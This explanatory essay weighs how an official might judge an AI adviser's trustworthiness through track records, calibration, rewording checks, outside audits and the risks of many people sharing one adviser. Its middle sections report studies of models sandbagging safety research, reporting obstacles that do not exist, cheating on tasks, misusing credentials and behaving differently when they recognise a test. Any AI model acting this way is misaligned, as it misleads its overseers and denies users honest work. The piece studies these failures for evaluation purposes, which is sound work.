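Goldman thought track records may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still go outside on the day and see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. This evidence is easier to collect for AI than for human experts, because a developer can run a model on 10,000 old cases overnight.

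### What a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant has answered *n* questions whose answers later came to light, and got every one right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians define a 95% upper bound on *p* as the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

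p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one case a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 months |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 577 years |

A developer can collect cases much faster than one a week, but the formula works only if the cases are independent and representative. If the 300 cases are ten nearly identical questions about each of 30 companies, they may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, which would put the bound near 10%.

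Representative cases come from the same range of situations in which the official will use the assistant. If it has handled 30,000 corporate filings without a mistake, she can be confident about the next one. But that record puts no bound on the chance that it is wrong about an agent that asks not to be switched off, and another 30,000 filings wouldn't change that. She could argue that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, but she would have to base that argument on her understanding of the case, not on the number of filings.

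A new version of the model causes a similar problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Because developers now replace their models every few months, few versions build up a long record.

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to keep changing a task until the tested model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search like this may find a failure too rare to turn up in thousands of ordinary cases. But if it finds nothing, testers can't infer a failure rate, because the result depends on how good the search was.

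### Models that recognise a test

Test cases are also unrepresentative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result.

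Hsu and Arnesen looked for such a difference in six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

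The models seem to have misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated real warnings as tricks. In a further experiment, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately.

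*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the more familiar pattern in a quick experiment on a single task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found that recognising a test shaped at least one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

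Test results could therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use. Tests can still help the official choose between two assistants, because OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. But they are a poor guide to how often the one she chooses will fail.

### Honest confidence

An adviser that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its stated confidence shows when to doubt it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how closely stated confidence matches results. It is the average squared difference between the adviser's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

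Suppose three assistants answer the same 20 questions and each gets 14 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every answer | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for every answer | 0.27 |
| C | 90% for ten answers, of which nine are right, and 50% for the other ten, of which five are right | 0.17 |

A and C are both calibrated, but only C shows its user which answers are less reliable. B's overconfidence makes it do worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

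An adviser gains nothing under this rule by bluffing. If its real chance of being right is *p* and it states *q*, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on what the adviser states, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For B, the second part is 0.25², or about 0.06, which is the difference between its score and A's.

An adviser can be skilled in a subject and still have misplaced confidence about parts of it. In a biology exercise described in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, most participants said they couldn't have completed their task in the time allowed without the model. Yet Anthropic concluded that the model was poorly calibrated about how new its ideas were, according to passages thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An adviser with that weakness could easily treat the official's new question as a familiar one.

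The official can use the Brier score for parts of her case. The assistant might give a probability that a court will uphold the suspension, or that the agent will keep its memories when someone restarts it, and she can later compare these estimates with what happened. But if it gives a 15% chance that the agent has interests, she can never score that estimate, because no event will settle the question. Good calibration on the other questions is some reason to take the 15% seriously, but only if the same habits produce honest confidence on both kinds of question.

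### Readable reasons and reworded questions

The official can also read the assistant's reasons to check its facts and look for gaps, but she learns about the assistant itself only if those reasons reflect how it reached its answer. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding needless steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated cyberattacks, a model often gave invalid justifications and attacked even where it had said, when asked, that this would harm real people.

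OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work. The comparison revealed this gap, which Astra's reasoning had mostly left out. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and suspects that the model treats the safety tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly.

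The official can run a similar check by rewording her question in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by writing "pause" instead of "suspend". If the assistant answers yes to one version and no to the other, one of the answers must be wrong. So if it reverses itself on 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of its answers are wrong:

error rate ≥ reversal rate ÷ 2

This test is valuable because it needs no answer key. But passing it isn't enough to earn trust, since an assistant could make the same mistake in every wording. The official also has to decide which rewordings shouldn't change the advice, and people may disagree about that too when the question is philosophical.

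### Outside auditors

The official can't learn from the assistant's answers, or from the reasons it gives, what its training rewarded or whether its developer has hidden a problem. An auditor inside the company might find out. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let outsiders in, though on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the details, including Anthropic's comparison with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms of those agreements appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*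 and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | An agreed subject for each, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
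| Access | Internal tools on a par with the company's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records, but not internal messages |
| Talking to staff | Much as colleagues do, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can't use what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

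METR may state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified. Similarly, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic's terms are much closer to what an auditor needs than OpenAI's. METR wants the same access as an employee studying the same questions, including access to training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI concedes that METR's first assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it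 expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic accepts that pooled or government funding would be better. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

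Both companies gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Governments don't necessarily have more leverage. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI, though AISI's December results include an early version of Mythos 5.2.

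These audits mainly test whether models evade control. A good report from METR could give the official some evidence about an assistant's loyalty, which she has almost no other way to get, but it wouldn't show that the assistant is competent on machine consciousness. To learn more, she would need an auditor to examine what graders rewarded when the assistant answered questions about AI rights, and whether the developer's commercial interests influenced the graders.

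### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence the official needs depends on what she will do with the advice and what a mistake would cost. Suppose she will accept an expected loss of $1,000 per ruling from the assistant's errors. If a wrong ruling costs $100,000, the failure rate has to be below 1%, and she needs about 300 clean, representative cases to support that. If it costs $10 million, she needs about 30,000. In general,

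cases needed ≈ 3 × cost of a mistake ÷ acceptable expected loss

She can therefore make up for missing evidence by making mistakes less harmful. If she wrongly suspends the agent but keeps its stored state, the owner may lose a few weeks of business, whereas nobody can restore the agent if she wrongly deletes it. The table shows a reasonable scale of evidence for her office.

| Use of the assistant | If she can reverse the result | If she can't |
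|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Its ideas are often useful, and she can check them | The same, and she also looks for options it left out |
| Recommendation | Honest confidence on similar questions, and steady answers under rewording | The same, plus an audit for hidden interests and a second adviser with different sources |
| Delegated decision | A long record on similar cases, with a person watching for failures | A record long enough for the cost of a mistake, which no new kind of case can have |

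She has to be honest with herself about which row describes her, because signing whatever the assistant recommends counts as delegation. A reversible decision can also become irreversible. A company whose agent is suspended may go bankrupt within a month, and restoring the agent after that wouldn't undo the harm to its owner.

### Should AI make the largest decisions?

Some people want AI to do more than advise. In an interview with Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, said he considers handing high-stakes decisions to AI the most likely route to a great future. He thinks locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and drifting without direction would be barely better. He would rather have AI systems that people trust to do moral philosophy. The transfer of power could happen through elected AI representatives, or without a vote as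 people gradually lost influence.

A simple version of the case for going beyond advice runs:

1. People have often been badly wrong about morality, and probably still are.
2. A good enough AI system would make fewer of these mistakes.
3. An adviser prevents a mistake only if people listen to it.
4. So people would avoid more mistakes by letting such a system decide.

The third premise has some support from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that adding a person to a stronger AI system usually made the results worse. The interview also covers the argument that if digital minds come to vastly outnumber people and deserve political rights, ordinary democratic principles might give them most of the power. That argument depends on the answer to the official's question, because a system with no interests has no claim to a vote.

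The difficulty is in the second premise. Such a system may be possible, but people would have to recognise it before they handed over power, and the interview raises doubt about whether they could tell if an AI was better at philosophy than they are. Track records and Brier scores work only when the answers are known, and rewording a question exposes only some errors. The evidence is therefore weakest on moral questions, where Adelstein expects the greatest benefit. The evidence is much stronger for frequent decisions with visible results, such as balancing the electricity supply on a grid, and few people object when machines make those.

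Adelstein and his interviewer also discussed whether people should be able to take power back from an AI or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't follow the sirens. A permanent handover would prevent people from overruling the AI when it reached a correct but unwelcome conclusion, such as that they must stop exploiting some creature. It would also prevent them from stopping an AI that was wrong, and they might not be able to tell the two situations apart. Humanity could make a permanent handover only once, so it couldn't learn from earlier ones.

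Limiting AI to advice also has drawbacks, because people will sometimes ignore good advice and will decide more slowly than a machine could. An adviser that can talk people into almost anything may still hold most of the power. The advisory role protects people only if they can reject bad advice and sometimes do.

People can delegate some decisions to AI and keep others for themselves. Cotton-Barratt hopes that a better understanding of automated philosophy will help people agree on which parts of thinking they should not delegate. Delaware could begin with a narrow rule that lets an AI system suspend an agent for 48 hours when the agent exceeds its permitted limits, as long as the system saves the agent's state and alerts a person. Delaware could extend such powers as the system's track record grows, and leave any decision to delete an agent to the committee.

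## What happens when most people use the same few advisers

If Delaware lets an AI system suspend agents and the arrangement works, other states may copy it, and their officials may consult the same assistant on hard cases. A flaw that would have led to one bad ruling could then affect such rulings across the country, though good advice would spread just as widely.

### Advice for people who had none

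A governor can phone a law professor, but a town clerk or a tenant facing eviction usually has nobody to ask. An AI assistant costs little and answers at once, so wide use could help people who now decide alone the most. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually do better with AI help than without it.

Automated advice could help officials because new problems often arrive faster than experts can meet to discuss them. In an entry summarised by AI Impacts, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley recommend government advisers that answer the questions people should have asked. Such an adviser would have told the Delaware official about reversible suspension. Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley expect these systems to summarise human experts' views at first, then guide the discussion, and eventually supply most of it. Governments have been slow to start, partly because they doubt the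 systems are reliable.

Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote before the local elections in May, and one in seven were open to it. Erikson thinks governments should reduce the risks of such advice but keep it available. Without it, someone with one free evening to compare 15 parties might vote knowing less, or not vote.

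### One mistake, a million times

Suppose a million people face the same choice, and advice on it is wrong 1% of the time. They might each have a separate adviser who errs independently of the others, or they might all share one.

| | A million separate advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong choices | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual result | Between about 9,700 and 10,300 | None |
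| Bad result | Slightly over 10,300 | 1,000,000, with a probability of 1% |

If every wrong choice costs $100, the expected loss is $1 million either way. But some harms grow faster than the number of mistakes, because a hospital that can treat ten extra patients can't treat ten thousand. If the damage grows with the square of the number of mistakes, the shared adviser does about 100 times as much expected damage:

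(0.01 × 1,000,000²) ÷ 10,000² = 100

The shared adviser's usual result also makes it look safer than it is, because people ask it many questions. If it has a 1% chance of misleading everybody on each question, the chance that it does so at least once over 300 unrelated questions is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

On the other hand, a shared mistake is easier to find. If an adviser has a million users and one in 10,000 reports a mistake, the developer gets 100 complaints, and one correction protects everyone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) suggest in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination in hiring might be easier to detect and remove if all firms used one algorithm. They also argue that, contrary to a common fear, a single algorithm would not leave more people without work. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten will be left without a job however the firms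 rank them.

User complaints work well for catching errors like a wrong date or dose. But if the shared adviser is wrong about whether AI agents have interests, no user can prove it, and few people may still hold a different view and point out the error.

Using several companies' models doesn't necessarily spread the risk. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that events had since settled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If *k* forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

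k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the three models, this gives about 1.2, slightly less than Spiro's figure of 1.3. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3.

Some of this correlation would appear even among excellent forecasters, because they would all be wrong when something unlikely happened. Unlikely events can't explain all of it, since human forecasters on the site that supplied the questions did much better than any of the models. However, the humans may have had more recent information.

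Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to those human forecasters after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found none. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and skilled forecasters are probably the people least likely to copy a chatbot. Before the launch, the forecasters' errors varied across subjects in a similar way to the models' errors, although with only five subjects this could be chance. If the pattern is real, the models learned people's existing biases, and their advice may repeat a bias the user already has.

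### Voting questions in November 2026

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of chatbots' advice on the US midterm elections. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots: Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude told a voter in Michigan that the deadlines for registering online and by post were later than they were.

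| Chatbot | Wrong or outdated answers to questions about how to vote |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT | 1 in 10 |

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results from the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

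If ten million people each asked one such question, a rate of 5.9% would produce 590,000 potentially misleading answers. Far fewer people would lose their vote, because many would already be registered or would check the date elsewhere. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had searched for election information with AI. It also describes a stricter test by the start-up Forum AI, in which almost 40% of the answers from eight models contained at least one factual error.

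Chatbots have probably improved since early 2024, when election officials and researchers rated more than half of five models' answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). The tests used different questions and standards, so the difference between their percentages doesn't directly measure the improvement.

In the nonprofit's test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. That made errors easier to catch, because a voter who asked a second chatbot would often have found a disagreement and looked up the rule. Voting rules have an official answer, which some chatbots find more reliably than others. Forecasts have no such source, which may be why Spiro's models shared errors.

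Several chatbots can pick up the same falsehood from the web. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* recounts how a BBC journalist spent 20 minutes on a fake blog post that named him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating parts of it, but Claude was not. Political campaigns already write pages for chatbots to find, and these pages become more useful to them as more voters rely on chatbots.

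### Do opinions and ideas narrow?

Chatbots can also steer people towards a few familiar options without getting any facts wrong. In 2025 a Dutch regulator found that four chatbots directed voters to just two of the country's 15 parties in 56% of interactions. Some concentration is reasonable, since large parties suit many voters. A 2026 test in Hungary is more informative because the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote its fictional voters' profiles from the parties' own positions, so each profile had a best match. When given detailed profiles based on the positions of Tisza, an opposition party, ChatGPT failed to recommend it in 90% of tests. Tisza had risen quickly after 2024, so the training text may have contained little about it.

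These tests measured advice, not whether it narrowed voters' opinions. NPR's reporters found that chatbots mostly followed the user's stated views. Posing as voters with different politics, they asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed suitable candidates once the reporters claimed to be in a hurry. Advice like this could leave the country as divided as before while voters within each side converge on a few candidates.

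Research on computer code suggests that what AI makes more uniform depends on what people delegate to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined Kaggle data science contest entries and found that AI help was making the style of the code more uniform, while approaches to the problem stayed diverse. Programmers' work converged on common defaults where they left choices to the model, but remained varied where they made the choices themselves. If the Delaware official asks only for help with wording, her ruling may resemble other states' rulings only in style, but if she asks what to do, the decisions themselves may converge.

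Models may also fail to differ when differing would be useful. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices in a game even when the rules rewarded them for diverging, while human players adjusted their choices.

Uniform choices can prevent people from learning which option is best. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a single algorithm. Suppose a town has two new restaurants, and the better one serves its first few customers badly. An adviser that always recommends the higher-rated restaurant will stop sending people to the better one, so its rating will never recover. If the town has several advisers that don't share their data, one of them will probably have data from a good night and will keep recommending it. In simulations of 1,000 people choosing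 between two options, separate groups more often gathered enough evidence to identify the better one, and the researchers proved that this holds generally if the process runs for long enough.

Some remedies could preserve variety. An adviser can sometimes recommend a less-tested option, as search engines already do, and a few users who ignore the advice may provide enough variety. A developer could also pool many different algorithms into one. In the hiring simulations, the pooled system did slightly better than separate algorithms, but it requires building the separate ones first. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Black and colleagues' finding that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so variety needn't reduce accuracy much.

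States deciding how to regulate AI agents are in the same position as the customers choosing among restaurants. If officials in all 50 states follow advice to suspend a misbehaving agent, nobody will find out whether fining its owner would have worked better.

### What happens to skill

People might catch more of a shared adviser's mistakes if they could still do the work themselves. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how a short period of AI help affects this ability. In their first experiment, a random group of Americans did 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could supply the answers. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, while people who had worked alone solved 74%.

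That comparison exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants could pass with AI help. In a second experiment they screened people beforehand, and the gap among the remaining 585 shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The drop was concentrated among those who had mainly asked the AI for answers.

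| Use of the AI in the second experiment | Problems solved after it was gone |
|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% |
| Not at all, though it was available | 89% |
| None available | 77% |

The groups had started out about equally good at fractions, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, so it may have measured missed practice, or annoyance at losing a tool, more than lasting loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a separate experiment with logic puzzles, in which people asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. If everyone can get cheap advice, people may therefore practice less overall.

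The best-known evidence about longer use comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how well 19 experienced doctors did in procedures without AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

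*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several objections from critics. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to work with AI.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thin, and none of it concerns judgement about unfamiliar decisions. The worry is still reasonable, because an official who approves an assistant's drafts for five years gets little practice at writing her own. A society may not need everybody to keep the skill if enough people do, and it can require those people to practise, as airlines require pilots to. Delaware could have its committee decide every tenth case before seeing the assistant's answer.

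### Losing the old way of learning

People accumulated useful practices by imitating whoever seemed to be doing well, long before anyone could test a theory. Rudolf Laine, whose account of wisdom relies on these inherited practices, argues that AI may weaken this process. Imitators usually don't know which habit matters. According to one story, mathematicians copied Paul Erdős's habit of touching walls as he walked, in case it explained his success. A few useful habits still spread among thousands of useless ones, because the people who have them keep doing well.

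Laine's argument can be set out in steps:

1. An AI system may want different things from the people who copy it, and it can do things they can't, so they can't safely learn from it by blind imitation.
2. If AI does most of the science, success in science no longer marks out the people whose habits are worth copying.
3. Human success may then depend mainly on handling AI well, which reveals less about a person's other qualities.
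4. AI writing also tends towards the average, which leaves fewer unusual ideas for anyone to pick up.
5. So people will accumulate less wisdom by imitation.

The second step is weaker outside work. People will still raise children, keep friends and care for dying parents, and their neighbours will see the results. Imitation has also preserved many harmful customs, so losing some of it wouldn't be all bad.

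AI systems could go through the same process faster. A person may need months to learn a successful colleague's methods, whereas developers can copy a successful AI system at once and use it everywhere. Whether this produces wisdom depends on why systems get copied. If the most persuasive system is copied most, persuasiveness will spread whether or not the system's advice is good. Laine therefore wants developers to make it hard for a system to get copied more by gaining influence.

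A shared adviser could also detect effects too small for any village to notice. Suppose a food raises the risk of a birth defect from 2% to 3%. No family would see the connection, but there would be about 3,000 cases among 100,000 pregnancies with the food and about 2,000 among 100,000 without it. The Fijian taboo on sharks may have taken generations to develop, but an adviser that followed up on its advice could learn of such a risk in a year. It would need people's consent, and it would need them to make different choices so that it could compare the results.

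Laine suggests using AI to simulate unprecedented situations. Governments already run war games in which experts play the leaders of other countries, and AI could make these cheap enough for a state committee to run one before it adopts a rule. But a simulation built on one model's assumptions would repeat that model's mistakes.

### Who pays for sound advice?

Good judgement has to arrive in time and people have to choose it, but they often choose advice that pleases them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were 13% more willing to return to a flattering adviser than to a critical one. If that meant 13% more users staying each month, after a year the flatterer would have kept about four times as many of its original users as its rival (1.13¹² ≈ 4.3). Real users have other reasons to stay, so this only illustrates how a small preference can compound. Advertising may make the problem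 worse. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing adverts in ChatGPT, which gives a company a reason to steer conversations towards topics that suit its advertisers.

Buyers who can see the results of advice have better incentives. An investment firm that loses money on flattering forecasts will look for a better forecaster, and a hospital can count its missed diagnoses. Companies will probably pay for AI that is good at judgements they can check in this way. Much less money depends on whether an adviser is right about machine consciousness, and the customer can't tell whether the advice was right.

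That is one reason to take seriously Wei Dai's fear that philosophical skill will lag behind skill in science and coding. He often imagines an AI system that serves its user faithfully while events move very fast. The system must decide which alliances to join, how to answer threats and whether to redesign itself. The user may be no better at philosophy than the system, and the system can't reliably predict what the user would conclude after years of thought.

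Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to expect a shorter lag. Most philosophy needs no laboratory, so once AI systems can do it well, they could make progress quickly while the sciences wait for experiments. This is plausible for producing arguments, but faster thinking will help less if the slow part is finding out which arguments are sound.

### A wisdom explosion

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating loop. Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, proposes that developers aim for a similar loop in wisdom instead. He would prefer the loop to include both people and AI systems, perhaps across a group of cooperating organisations. A wiser group is better at telling good advisers from bad ones and noticing which assumptions to question, so each gain in wisdom should make the next one easier.

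This shows that one improvement can lead to another, but not that the improvements would get larger each time. Suppose each round of improvement is *r* times as large as the one before. If *r* is 0.5 and the first round adds 10 points on some scale of wisdom, all later rounds together add only another 10. An explosion requires *r* to be greater than 1, and Leong gives no reason to think it is. But he says the process might be useful even if it doesn't go very far.

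His case that it would be safer, an example of differential technological development, depends largely on who would want it. He argues that reckless people tend to value power over wisdom, and that they would find it harder to start the loop because they would choose bad advisers. If they did get a wise system, it might show them their foolishness. He also hopes wisdom needs less powerful models than an intelligence explosion would, because the wisest people aren't always the cleverest. He concedes that OpenAI's o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer, made this less likely.

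Each round could also pass on an early mistake about what counts as wise, as with the ladder of AI graders. Leong thinks the main requirement at the start is not being too ideological to escape a bad pattern. But members of an ideological group rarely think their group is ideological, and a flattering adviser would reassure them that it isn't.

A sceptic can object that companies will do all this anyway as ordinary work on AI capabilities. That seems right for much of it, because better forecasting, error-spotting and planning are worth a lot of money. Leong himself accepts that if an intelligence explosion is feasible, a wisdom explosion may be more feasible too.

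The objection is weakest for variety among advisers, because markets have little reason to supply it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can each gain by adopting the same, slightly more accurate algorithm and still be worse off collectively, because their decisions no longer draw on independent information. Hedden and Raghavan stress that the loss in such models is modest and arises only under particular conditions. When firms can freely choose independent methods, the overall result is always at least half as good as the best possible one, and usually much closer to it. But those results are about hiring, where a firm can profit from spotting a candidate everyone else has missed. If Delaware paid for a second, differently built assistant and discovered a flaw in the one that every state uses, the other 49 states would benefit without paying.
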